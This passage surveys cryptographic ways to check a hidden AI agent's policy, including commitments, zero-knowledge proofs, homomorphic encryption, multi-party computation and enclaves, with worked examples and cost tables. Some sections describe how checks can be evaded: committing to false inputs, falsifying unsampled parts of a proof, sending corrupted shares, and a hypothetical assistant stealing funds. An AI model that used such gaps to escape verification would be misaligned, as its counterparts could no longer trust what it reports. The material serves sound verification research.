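If the retailer runs the test server itself, the supplier needs a way to check the server's answers without trusting the retailer. The retailer can give the supplier a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the hidden policy so that the retailer can't change it later without detection. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the supplier that a statement about the committed policy is true, without revealing anything else. If the retailer could prove everything the supplier cares about this way, premise 2 would be false, because checking an agent would no longer require its policy.

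### A commitment and a proof in small numbers

Suppose the retailer's policy contains a single setting, which is 0 if the agent always keeps discounted orders and 1 if it may cancel them. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) describes a simple way to commit to such a bit. Both firms know two numbers, g and h, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by a prime q. The retailer picks a secret random exponent r, then sends gʳ to commit to 0 or hʳ to commit to 1.

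Take q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. With r = 5, the commitment to 0 is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. But 3² is also 9, so the supplier can't tell whether the 9 stands for 0 or 1. With numbers this small, the retailer could cheat by later claiming either one. If q is hundreds of digits long and g and h are random, nobody knows a practical way to find both exponents on an ordinary computer, so the retailer can't switch.

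The retailer can now prove that the setting is 0 by showing that it knows an exponent of 2 that gives 9, without revealing the exponent. A method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr takes three messages:

1. The retailer picks another random exponent, 7, and sends 2⁷, which leaves 13.
2. The supplier sends a random challenge, 2.
3. The retailer computes 7 + 2 × 5 = 17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 11 and sends 6.

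The supplier checks that 2⁶ equals 13 × 9². Both leave a remainder of 18, so it accepts.

This proof has the three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier, and a retailer that knows the exponent can answer any challenge. Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost always fails. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same first message could calculate the exponent from the two answers, so a retailer that doesn't know the exponent can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a correct guess is extremely unlikely.

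Zero knowledge means the supplier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The supplier could have written the whole conversation alone, by choosing the challenge 2 and the answer 6 first and then working out that the opening message has to be 13, so the conversation can't contain any information about the secret exponent.

In practice, the retailer usually computes the challenge from a hash of its own messages, so the supplier can check the finished proof at any time without helping to produce it. An extension of the method shows that at least one of several commitments contains a 1, without revealing which. A prover can commit to every intermediate bit of a calculation and prove each step, and so show that any program ran correctly on hidden data.

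To prove something about a whole policy, the retailer commits to the code and weights, and the two firms agree on an exact statement about them. The retailer then computes a proof from the hidden policy, and the supplier checks it against the commitment. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) follows a similar sequence for confidential contracts, such as one governing a rental deposit. The landlord and tenant record a commitment to their contract on a public blockchain, and a proof later links the result of evaluating the contract to that commitment. The blockchain can then release the deposit without anyone publishing the terms. However, sealed hardware evaluates the contract, so the parties have to trust that hardware as well as the mathematics.

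### One answer or every answer

Proving that the committed agent kept the order in one scenario does not prove that it keeps the order in every scenario, though people often confuse the two claims.

A proof about one scenario covers a single run of the policy. The supplier sends an invented offer, and the retailer proves that the committed agent did not cancel, without revealing the price at which it bought. The retailer also can't answer with a better-behaved program than the one it committed to. It has to commit before it sees the scenarios, or it could train an agent to pass them. But the supplier is still testing only a sample of scenarios, so it needs the same 299 as it would without proofs.

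Nobody can test every scenario. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different messages of just ten tokens. With ordinary code, a programmer can reason about all possible messages at once. If the only line that cancels orders runs only when no discount was taken, the agent keeps its discounted orders whatever message it receives. A neural network has no such line, because its answer comes from millions or billions of weights acting together. Cooper and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can prove much about the output of a large one. Zero-knowledge techniques don't solve this, because they only hide a proof that the owner must already have.

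The retailer can sometimes avoid the problem by putting a small program between the network and the outside world. The network proposes actions, and the program blocks any cancellation of a discounted order. The retailer then only has to prove a property of the small program, however complex the network is.

The owner can also take a middle course and prove how well a committed model does on inputs that an auditor picks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents such a method for a text of 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The estimated time to prove the operations it covers rises from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. A good score on the auditor's text doesn't guarantee a good score on other texts.

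### Hiding a formal proof

If the retailer has a formal proof that its program never cancels a discounted order, it can convince the supplier of this without revealing the program or the proof. Checking a formal proof is mechanical, since every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The retailer therefore commits to the program and the text of the proof, then proves in zero knowledge that a proof checker accepts them. Checking one proof of limited length replaces checking the program on every possible input. Canetti and colleagues use this idea in their general construction.

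Researchers have built such a system for one narrow task, proving that two regular expressions are equivalent. Regular expressions are patterns that software uses to search text, and two of them are equivalent if they match exactly the same texts. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents the protocol, called Crêpe. Equivalence is a claim about infinitely many texts, but the prover only has to show that it knows a valid finite proof.

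Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to use when the property refers to the counterpart's program and that program is also secret. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the two delivery firms keep their programs secret, neither can write a proof that its program cooperates with the other's, because it has never seen the other program. Exchanging commitments doesn't help, since a commitment is designed to hide its contents.

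The firms could instead agree on a public specification that mentions neither program. It would require a program to cooperate with any program that comes with a valid proof of meeting the same specification. The specification refers to itself, but a program can satisfy it by running a public proof checker and cooperating when the checker accepts. Each firm can prove that its own program does this without seeing the other firm's program, and a program that defects against partners with valid proofs can't get a valid proof itself.

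The two firms then have to agree on the text of the specification, much as Tennenholtz's players have to agree on the text of their programs. The rest of each program stays secret. But a fixed specification may not be enough if the deal depends on how each hidden program would respond to the other firm's private facts, such as its costs. In that case, the firms need a way to compute on both secrets together.

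### Auctions with hidden rules

Economists have usually assumed that a seller who wants buyers to trust the rules of a sale has to publish them. But published rules can reveal private information such as the seller's cost, which a buyer who knows what demand the seller expects can work out from the seller's best price. The traditional alternative is a trusted intermediary, who may leak the secret. Canetti and colleagues recount that Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a poem and asked his publisher for a bid. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher bid exactly that much.

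Their protocol needs no lawyer. The seller first sends a commitment to the rules and a proof that they have certain properties, for example that no buyer can gain by lying about what the item is worth to her. The buyer then states her value, and the seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed rules produce it for that value. Canetti and colleagues show that this works for any set of rules, and that the buyer learns practically no more than she would from an honest intermediary. The guarantee depends on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

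In their simplest example, a seller commits to a single hidden price. Suppose prices are whole dollars from 0 to 15 and the seller chooses $11, which is 1011 in binary. The seller commits to each of the four bits separately. The buyer says the item is worth $8 to her, so there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least $9 without revealing it.

In binary, 9 is 1001. A four-digit binary number is at least 9 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other three is also 1. The seller therefore proves that the first commitment contains a 1 and that at least one of the others does, without revealing which. The buyer learns only that the price is between $9 and $15.

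If the buyer had offered $12, she would have bought the item for $11, and the seller would have opened all four commitments to show that this was the price. The price therefore stays hidden only if the sale fails. Even then, the buyer learns a lower limit on the price. A seller who kept the same price would reveal a little more each time a higher offer failed, just as the retailer's agent reveals its price limit in ten answers.

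With two items for sale, some of the rules stay hidden even after a purchase. Suppose a protocol always sells a buyer whichever item is the better deal for her. She values one item at $9 and the other at $10, and the protocol sells her the first for $5. Since she gains $4, she can infer that the second item costs at least $6, but not its exact price. However, cryptography can't hide what follows from the outcome, and in some cases that includes all the hidden rules. Canetti and colleagues mention a type of auction with hidden weights in which a single outcome, together with the bids, reveals every weight.

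In another of their examples, the proof covers every possible buyer at once. A seller offers a 50% chance of winning an item for one hidden price and the remaining 50% for a second hidden price. The buyer states her value for the item. If half that value is below the first price, she buys nothing. Otherwise she buys the first 50%, and she also buys the remaining 50% if half her value is at least the second price.

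Suppose the first price is $6 and the second is $2. A buyer who values the item at $10 gets nothing if she is honest, because half of 10 is less than 6. If she claims to value it at $12, she gets the item for $8 and gains $2. The researchers prove that no buyer can gain by lying exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller therefore needs to prove only one inequality between two hidden numbers, and a smartwatch can do the calculation. Nobody has a theorem that reduces a large neural network's behavior on every input to a check this simple.

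### True proofs from false inputs

In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a gateway that lets one AI agent prove to another a fact about a private number. In the case study, a trading agent has to show a risk agent that a client's order is no larger than $10 million. The risk agent doesn't need to know that the order is for $7.35 million.

The trading agent uses a commitment that allows subtraction. The gateway subtracts the committed amount from the public cap and gets a commitment to the difference, $2.65 million, without learning its value. The agent then proves that both the amount and the difference are between zero and the largest 32-bit number. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be negative and the agent couldn't produce a valid proof.

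Proving that one 32-bit number lies in the range took 6.2 milliseconds on a single virtual processor, and checking the 608-byte proof took 1.0 millisecond. The cap requires two range checks, so the whole proof may take about twice as long, which is still fast enough to use on every order. Each proof includes the order's reference and a fresh random number from the gateway, so the agent can't reuse it for a different order. The agents can't write their own tests, because a compromised agent would choose a cap it could always meet.

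But an agent about to place a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million and correctly prove that the committed number is below the cap. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the overhead of proofs.

One remedy is to have the computer that records the orders sign the commitment. Another is to run a known program in sealed hardware, have it read the number from the official record, and tie the hardware's signed statement to the proof. Gopalakrishna implemented the second remedy but tested it only with a mock authority in place of real hardware. Real hardware would show which program made the commitment but not what data the program received, so the program would also need its own encrypted connection to the official record.

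*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses notarized records of encrypted web connections to prove what a website sent to an agent. Calls to a website with this proof typically took less than three times as long as calls without it. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes, proving that a weather report came from a particular website doesn't prove that the report is accurate.

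The coffee supplier faces the same problem. Suppose the retailer proves that its agent cancels a discounted order only if the coffee is moldy. The retailer can still tell the agent that a good delivery is moldy, and the agent will cancel, as the proven rule allows. The supplier would need the agent's inputs to include a signed report from an independent laboratory. The machine seller from the earlier example would likewise need someone the buyer trusts to sign its cost figure.

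### What it costs to prove a language model's answer

Proofs about a language model's answer take far longer than proofs about a single number. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain why in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic, often with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and together these can need far more memory than the model itself.

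*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves a full pass through a model. The methods in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) save time by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation.

| | zkLLM | Song | Lim and Yong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-2-70B |
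| Weights | 7 billion | 0.6 billion | 70 billion |
| Part proved | all | random samples | 5 of 163 pieces |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | 450 seconds | 1,259 seconds |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 8 MiB | 4.34 MiB |
| Verification time | 2.36 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 46.3 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

Some estimates are much more discouraging. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, plus 23 days for commitments. The calculation assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token. But an owner can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment, and according to Xia and colleagues, recent systems prove a whole answer at once. One of them, DeepProve, can prove up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million weights.

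Short answers take more proving time per token, because much of the work depends on the size of the model and not on the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve's software took 104 seconds to prove a pass over 16 tokens with the same small model, and 526 seconds with a larger version of GPT-2. When Lim and Yong doubled the text from 8 to 16 tokens in their own system, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Packing twelve requests into one proof was 6.5 times faster than proving each separately.

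Proving times are falling quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier general-purpose system on the same hardware. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and token. By that measure, FlashProve, which also hides the weights, takes about one-fiftieth as long as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer chip. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

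If each scenario needs one pass through a model with 7 billion weights, the retailer could prove 299 answers with zkLLM in about 32 hours, and the coffee supplier could check them in 12 minutes. The supplier could reasonably accept those times for a year-long contract. Proving the answers would take much longer for an agent that searches the web and calls its model dozens of times before each purchase.

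The retailer would also have to use the version of the model that the proof covers. Most of these systems produce proofs for a version with rounded numbers, which doesn't always produce the same words as the original. In Lim and Yong's test, the two versions had the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. Song's system avoids this by checking the original model's calculations, allowing a margin for rounding errors.

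Sampling is a poor way for the supplier to save money, however, because a dishonest retailer might need to change only one word, from "keep" to "cancel". Song designed his system to catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it sells, which affects a large share of the calculation. At the default settings, a cheat can falsify just under half of the calculation or replace just under half of the tokens without any guarantee of detection. In Lim and Yong's run with the largest model, a single false piece of the calculation had less than a 2% chance of being selected for proof. The supplier should therefore insist on a full proof of the decision.

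### Whether trustworthiness can be written as a formula

Even a fast and complete proof needs an exact statement, and nobody knows how to write "this agent is trustworthy" as a formula. Gopalakrishna points out that whether a message is appropriate for a client doesn't reduce to arithmetic. Canetti and colleagues say that a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice is not having a clear statement to prove. They chose auctions partly because economists largely agree on which properties of an auction matter. Proving one property also leaves other behavior open, so a retailer that has proved it will never cancel can still pay late or find fault with every delivery.

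The best reply is that the counterpart only needs an agent that gains less by cheating than by keeping the deal, even if the agent isn't trustworthy, and a few simple limits may be enough to ensure this. In the savings example, Bobble earns $25,000 if its assistant is honest and $150,000 if it steals everything. Suppose Bobble proves that the software around the assistant can send Alice's money only to accounts in her name or to a list of large public funds. The assistant then can't steal her savings, whether or not it pretends to malfunction.

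If Alice also wants the assistant to use its own judgment, she can let it invest up to $20,000 elsewhere. The assistant could spend that money on worthless shares sold by a friend of Bobble's, and no formula can reliably distinguish a corrupt purchase from an honest mistake. But Bobble would gain at most $20,000 this way, less than the $25,000 it earns honestly, so it has no reason to cheat as long as cheating means losing its share of the profit.

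This reply fails when the valuable part of the job requires judgment. If the assistant could earn its $50,000 profit only by investing all of Alice's savings in small private companies, a limit tight enough to make theft unprofitable would also remove the profit. Alice would then need someone to judge the policy itself, perhaps an AI auditor that can read it without revealing its secrets.

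## Simulating an encrypted policy

The coffee supplier may want to run its own tests on the retailer's policy, perhaps with an AI auditor, instead of relying on what the retailer can prove. Homomorphic encryption would allow this, because it lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The supplier could then hold the whole policy without learning its secrets, which would make premise 3 false.

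### Arithmetic on hidden bits

In a simple version, far too small to be safe, the retailer picks a secret odd number, 101. To encrypt a bit, it adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. It might encrypt a 1 as 1 + 4 + 7 × 101 = 712, and another 1 as 1 + 6 + 4 × 101 = 411. To decrypt, it divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. The remainders here are 5 and 7, so both bits decrypt to 1.

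The supplier doesn't know the 101, but it can still multiply 712 by 411 to get 292,632. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 5 × 7 = 35, so the retailer would decrypt it as 1. The product of two encrypted bits decrypts to 1 only if both bits are 1, and their sum decrypts to 1 if exactly one of them is. These two operations are enough to build any calculation of a fixed length.

But the remainders grow. If the supplier multiplies again by an encrypted 1 with a remainder of 5, the remainder should be 175. Since 175 is more than 101, the retailer gets 74, which is even, and wrongly reads a 0. Real schemes have the same problem. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) explains that encrypted data can go through only so many operations before this noise has to be reset by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak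 and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds per bootstrap on an Nvidia H100 chip, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

The supplier also can't see which path the calculation takes. If a rule in the policy depends on a hidden price, the supplier has to compute both branches and combine them so that only the right one affects the result. It can't see when a loop has finished either, so it has to run every loop for an agreed maximum number of rounds.

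### Sending the policy in encrypted form

*Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, the post that warned agents not to hand over their source code, proposes handing it over encrypted. For the coffee firms, the protocol would work like this:

1. The retailer encrypts its policy with its own secret key and sends it to the supplier.
2. The supplier runs a program called a validator on the encrypted policy. The validator might try 299 offers and output 1 if the agent never cancels and 0 if it does. Still under encryption, it signs this verdict with the supplier's private key.
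3. The supplier can't read the result, so it sends it to the retailer, which decrypts it.
4. If the retailer finds a signed 0 or 1 and nothing else, it sends this back. The supplier then checks the signature.

Without the signature, the retailer could report a 1 whatever the verdict. The retailer's check in the last step prevents the supplier from using a validator that outputs the policy.

A reader of the post suspected that the supplier could learn much more. Once it knows that one encrypted result stands for 1, it could run other programs on the policy and see which results match that one. The post's author, bryjnar, correctly replied that this fails if the encryption is properly randomized. In the small scheme above, 712 and 411 both stand for 1, but only someone who knows the secret number 101 can tell.

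### What the supplier and the retailer can still do to each other

The supplier writes the validator and the retailer never sees it, so the supplier can ask whether the agent would pay more than $10.12 a kilo, and the retailer will decrypt the answer without knowing the question. The post acknowledges that the supplier can extract any single bit, including whether the agent gives in to a particular threat. Ten runs, each extracting one bit, would be enough to find the agent's price limit.

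A single run can leak more than one bit if the signature can carry extra data. In signatures based on Schnorr's method, the signer combines a random number with its secret exponent. The supplier knows its own exponent, so it can recover the random number from the finished signature. A dishonest validator could use the retailer's price limit in place of the random number, and the retailer would see only a valid signature on a 1.

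A simple way to avoid this is for the supplier to pick two long random codes before the test, one for each verdict, and give the retailer a hash (a short fingerprint) of each. The validator outputs one of the codes, and the retailer returns it only if its hash matches one of those two. The supplier then gets exactly one bit, though it still chooses what that bit reveals.

The retailer sees the verdict first, so it can claim that the connection failed whenever the verdict is bad. The supplier should treat a missing verdict as a 0, and should limit the number of attempts so that the retailer can't keep revising its policy until it passes. A better protocol can't entirely prevent the retailer from withholding the verdict. The cryptographer Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can guarantee, for every calculation, that either both sides get the result or neither does.

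The supplier also has a secret to protect, because its signing key is used in a calculation whose result the retailer decrypts. Although homomorphic encryption hides the data from the party computing on it, the party that decrypts the result may still learn how it was computed. The retailer knows that its two encrypted bits had remainders of 5 and 7. If the result has a remainder of 35, the supplier multiplied them, and if it is 12, the supplier added them. The noise in a real result could similarly reveal something about the signing key.

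To prevent this, the supplier needs circuit privacy. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) informally defines this to mean that the result reveals nothing about the function, even to someone with the secret key. The key holder necessarily learns the output itself. The definition covers only a retailer that follows the protocol, and a dishonest one could send malformed keys to extract the signing key. *Non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments for QMA, with preprocessing* (2019) states that some schemes hide the function even then, provided that a well-studied problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) explains that such a scheme gives the key holder no more than a single query to the function would, which here means one signed verdict on one policy.

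The last step of the protocol also carries a risk for the retailer. Kanpak and Unat mention an attack on the approximate encryption most often used for neural networks. It can recover the secret key if the side that computes gets decrypted results back. Their system avoids the attack by never returning decrypted results. The retailer has to return something, so it should send only the exact code, without the noisy digits around it, and use a new key for each test.

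### Two hidden policies and one agreed output

The post calls for a way for both sides to be sure which program had run on the policy, but doesn't offer one. Secure multi-party computation provides it. The parties agree on a function in advance, each supplies its own hidden input, and they learn only the agreed output. The retailer's input would be its policy, and the supplier's would be its 299 offers. The function would reveal whether the agent ever cancels, and the supplier couldn't replace it with one that reveals information about prices.

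The method also works when the result depends on both sides' secrets, as it does for the two delivery firms. Zero-knowledge proofs are poorly suited to their case.

Suppose each firm's policy is a single number, 1 if its agent will help a firm that also helps and 0 if it won't. Call the numbers x and y. Both agents should help if xy is 1. In all their arithmetic, the firms keep only the remainder after dividing by 100. Each firm splits its number into two random shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends the other to the other firm. For example, it could split 1 into 62 and 39, which add up to 101 and leave a remainder of 1. Neither share alone reveals anything about the original number.

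To add two hidden numbers, each firm just adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because it mixes one firm's shares with the other's. The standard approach, according to *SecureRouter* (2026), uses Beaver triples. These consist of two random numbers u and v and their product w, which the firms also hold only as shares. The firms reveal x − u and y − v, which look random because u and v are, and then use the identity

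xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + w.

No term on the right multiplies two hidden numbers, so each firm can calculate its share of the total by itself. If x and y are both 1, u is 4, v is 9 and w is 36, the firms reveal 97 and 92. Divided by 100, the four terms leave remainders of 24, 73, 68 and 36. These add up to 201, which leaves a remainder of 1, so both agents should help.

A more realistic function would run two longer policies against each other. Suppose each firm submits a policy that always helps, never helps, or helps only if the other would help. The function outputs "yes" if both agents would help. If it outputs "no", neither agent helps.

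A firm that submits either of the helpful policies learns from a "yes" that the other firm's policy is also helpful, but not which of the two it is. It learns from a "no" that the other firm's policy never helps. A firm that submits the policy that never helps always gets a "no", so it learns nothing.

The output shouldn't show each agent's action separately, because a firm whose policy never helps could then tell when the other firm's policy always helps, and exploit it to save 3 hours. A firm could also learn more about the other's policy by running the function repeatedly with different policies of its own, so the firms should agree to run it only once per deal. Even after a "yes", a firm can still keep its van at home unless something forces it to act on the policy it submitted.

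### Curious firms and cheating firms

Most of these protocols assume that the parties are honest but curious. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a 2025 survey, describes such parties as following the protocol while trying to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

A cheating firm can also change the output. Suppose the second delivery firm never helps, so the correct output is 0, and the firms' final shares are 40 and 60. The second firm sends 61 instead of 60. The first firm adds the shares, gets 101, reads it as a 1 and sends its van, which saves the second firm 3 hours. Cheating can expose secrets too. In 2021, "Muse: Secure Inference Resilient to Malicious Clients" showed that a cheating client could extract a neural network's weights from several protocols of this kind, with far fewer queries than it would need if it only studied the network's answers.

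A common defense is to attach a hidden tag to every hidden number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret k, which the firms hold only as shares. If the second firm adds 1 to its share of the output, it also has to add k, which it doesn't know, to its share of the tag. Real systems use such large numbers that guessing k almost never works.

With tags, the firms have to store and process roughly twice as many numbers. They also have to prepare tagged triples without trusting each other, which usually takes the most work. Some systems need less work because they guard against only one side. Muse protects against a cheating client and Fusion against a cheating server, but either delivery firm might cheat.

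Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data. Of these, 55 assume honest but curious parties, and only four protect against parties that cheat. Even those four can't ensure that a firm submits the policy it will actually use.

### How long it takes to run a hidden language model

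The table shows published results for individual systems. The figures for NEXUS, SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee come from Das and colleagues. NEXUS, Yu and colleagues' system, and Kanpak and Unat's system use homomorphic encryption. SIGMA and PUMA use secure multi-party computation, and BumbleBee combines the two methods.

| System | Weights | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
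| Kanpak and Unat | 0.12 billion | 544 seconds | none while the server works |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 billion | under 100 seconds | not stated |
| NEXUS | 8 billion | 52 seconds in batches of 32, about 28 minutes alone | not stated |
| SIGMA | 7–13 billion | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

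SIGMA's times are short partly because they leave out the preparation, when a trusted dealer hands out the keys. PUMA needs three parties that don't collude. Its first token takes longer than later ones, at about five minutes according to *From Models to Services* (2026). BumbleBee needs only the two firms, but its 5.6 GB would take seven and a half minutes to transfer over a 100-megabit connection.

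These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues considered only one of 1,891 possible pairs directly comparable, because the others differ in their security assumptions, how they simplify the model or which costs they count. For example, Kanpak and Unat's formula implies 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token for the same 8-billion-weight model that Yu and colleagues run in under 100 seconds.

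The largest model run in any of the conventional systems has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while leading public models have passed a trillion. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 2.3 hours per token with BumbleBee's method and 27 minutes with PUMA's. Newer systems are faster on small models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *EncFormer* that their system is 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as earlier systems that combine both methods.

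### Which policies are small enough

Most homomorphic systems encrypt the user's prompt and leave the model's weights readable on the server. This suits an agent whose secrets are all in its instructions. If the retailer had used a free model without further training, the supplier could run that model itself, with the retailer's instructions as the encrypted part of the prompt. The supplier could also give the encrypted instructions to its own AI auditor.

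*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights took 366 seconds on one H100. At that speed, processing 299 offers would take about 30 hours, if the instructions and the offer fit into 128 tokens and a one-word answer is enough. *Cerium* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that processing a prompt with a model of the same size took 43 seconds on several chips.

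But the retailer trained its model on past negotiations, so the weights are secret too. By a rough estimate, encrypting 8 billion weights would expand them from 16 GB to about 500 GB. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

The retailer could instead keep the weights and run the policy on the supplier's encrypted offers. The supplier would hold the key, so it would see the result first, and the retailer couldn't tailor its answers to offers it can't read. But the retailer could still run a program that behaves better than its real policy, so the supplier would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the real policy was used, which adds computation. The retailer would need circuit privacy to protect its weights, which Fan and colleagues' system doesn't attempt to protect.

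Long answers are impractical. If the delivery firms' agents were models with 7 billion weights, a 200-token answer would take 46 hours with BumbleBee. Oesterheld's program needs 19 simulations on average at e = 0.05, so the two firms would wait more than a month to find out whether to exchange an hour of help.

Smaller policies are practical now. Sullivan ran BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million weights, in 8 seconds, so a network of that size could classify 299 offers as "keep" or "cancel" in 40 minutes. Simple pricing rules are even easier to simulate. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar beet farmers traded production contracts through a secure multi-party computation. The farmers submitted how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and three servers calculated the market price without any of them seeing a bid.

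If an agent is a large model that reasons at length before it acts, its owner would do better with an enclave, which runs the policy at close to normal speed but requires both sides to trust the hardware.

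## Simulating policies inside sealed hardware

Unlike a person's memory, a program's data can be reliably erased. If the coffee supplier's testing program analyzes the retailer's policy inside a machine that neither firm can inspect, and the machine then erases everything except the verdict, the supplier never learns what the program processed. Premise 4, that nobody can take back what the counterpart has learned, would be false. The machine would need an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that hides what runs inside it even from the machine's owner.

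### How an enclave keeps a secret

Whoever administers an ordinary server can read its memory and change its programs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclaves in current server processors, prevent this. For the retailer's policy, the process works like this:

1. The processor isolates the enclave by blocking all other software on the machine, including the owner's operating system, from its memory.
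2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key, so nobody can read what is left behind.
3. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. It contains a hash of every layer, from the firmware up to the application. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the chip is genuine.
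4. The enclave also creates its own pair of keys and puts the public one in the attestation. If all the hashes match the software that the retailer has approved, the retailer uses this public key to encrypt the key to its policy. Only this enclave can then open the policy.

The retailer also sends a fresh random number that the attestation has to include, since the host could otherwise reuse an old one.

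A hash is useful only if the retailer knows which program it belongs to. The developers therefore publish the source code in a form that always produces an identical file, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. The processor's firmware, however, is closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer. But every customer gets the same firmware, so a host can't use a special version against one victim.

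Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that lets an administrator log in and copy files would still produce a valid attestation. Both firms therefore have to read the code, or pay someone they trust to read it, before they send anything.

### A simulation that erases itself

The two delivery firms could use an enclave to find out whether both of their agents would help. One firm rents a machine and starts an enclave containing a simulator, a public program that runs two policies against each other. Both firms have read its code. Each firm checks the attestation and uploads its policy in encrypted form. The simulator sends both firms a "yes" or a "no", deletes the policies and shuts down.

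Simulating a policy inside sealed hardware is much faster than computing on encrypted data. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from Nvidia's H100 enclave at less than 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia. If an agent normally takes 4 seconds to write a 200-token answer, the 19 simulations that Oesterheld's program needs on average would take about 80 seconds, compared with more than a month using BumbleBee.

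The firm that rents the machine gets little extra power. It can't get a second answer by restarting the enclave with the other firm's old upload, because the restarted enclave has new keys. But it can switch the machine off, and whoever controls the network connection could let one firm's verdict through and block the other's. As in the encrypted test, silence should count as a "no".

The policies are a harder problem, because neither firm can read the other's code and a hostile policy might leak the data it receives. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each firm hide any parts of its code that use only functions from an approved list. Multiplying two matrices, for example, can't send data anywhere. A separate program checks that the hidden code follows this rule. A policy can then pass information out only through its choice to help or not, and the simulator reports only the combined result.

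None of this prevents a firm from loading a helpful policy into the enclave and running a different one when the parcels arrive.

### Spur safes and the length of the report

The economist Robin Hanson described an early form of this arrangement in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy run by software copies of human minds. Most of these minds are temporary copies, which Hanson calls spurs, that exist for one short task. In a spur safe, copies of both parties examine each other in a sealed environment, and the safe then erases everything except a very short report from each copy to its original. In one version, a copy can study the other side's source code for hours but can report only that its original should sign the contract, shouldn't sign it, or might want to.

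Today the copies could be language models, which *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs in an enclave on an H100. In the original idea, each firm would want a signature on a report to be sure that it is real, but a safe that held the firms' own signing keys could misuse them. An enclave avoids this problem because it can sign the report with keys it created for itself.

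The length of a copy's report limits how much the original can learn, because the safe can erase the copy's memory but not what the copy has already reported. A yes-or-no report can halve the 1,024 possible values of the retailer's price limit, so ten reports are enough to find it. A report with three possible answers can cut the possibilities to about a third, so seven are enough. A supplier that gets a "no" would like to know the reason, but a 500-character explanation has room for about 4,000 bits, enough for 400 price limits.

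Short reports protect large secrets much better than small ones. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 128 billion bits, which is too much to extract from the sealed hardware one word at a time. But the machine seller's cost is either 20 or 80, so a single bit reveals it. The seller's main protection is that the buyer's copy can report only one word, so if it reports the cost, it can't also report whether the deal is safe.

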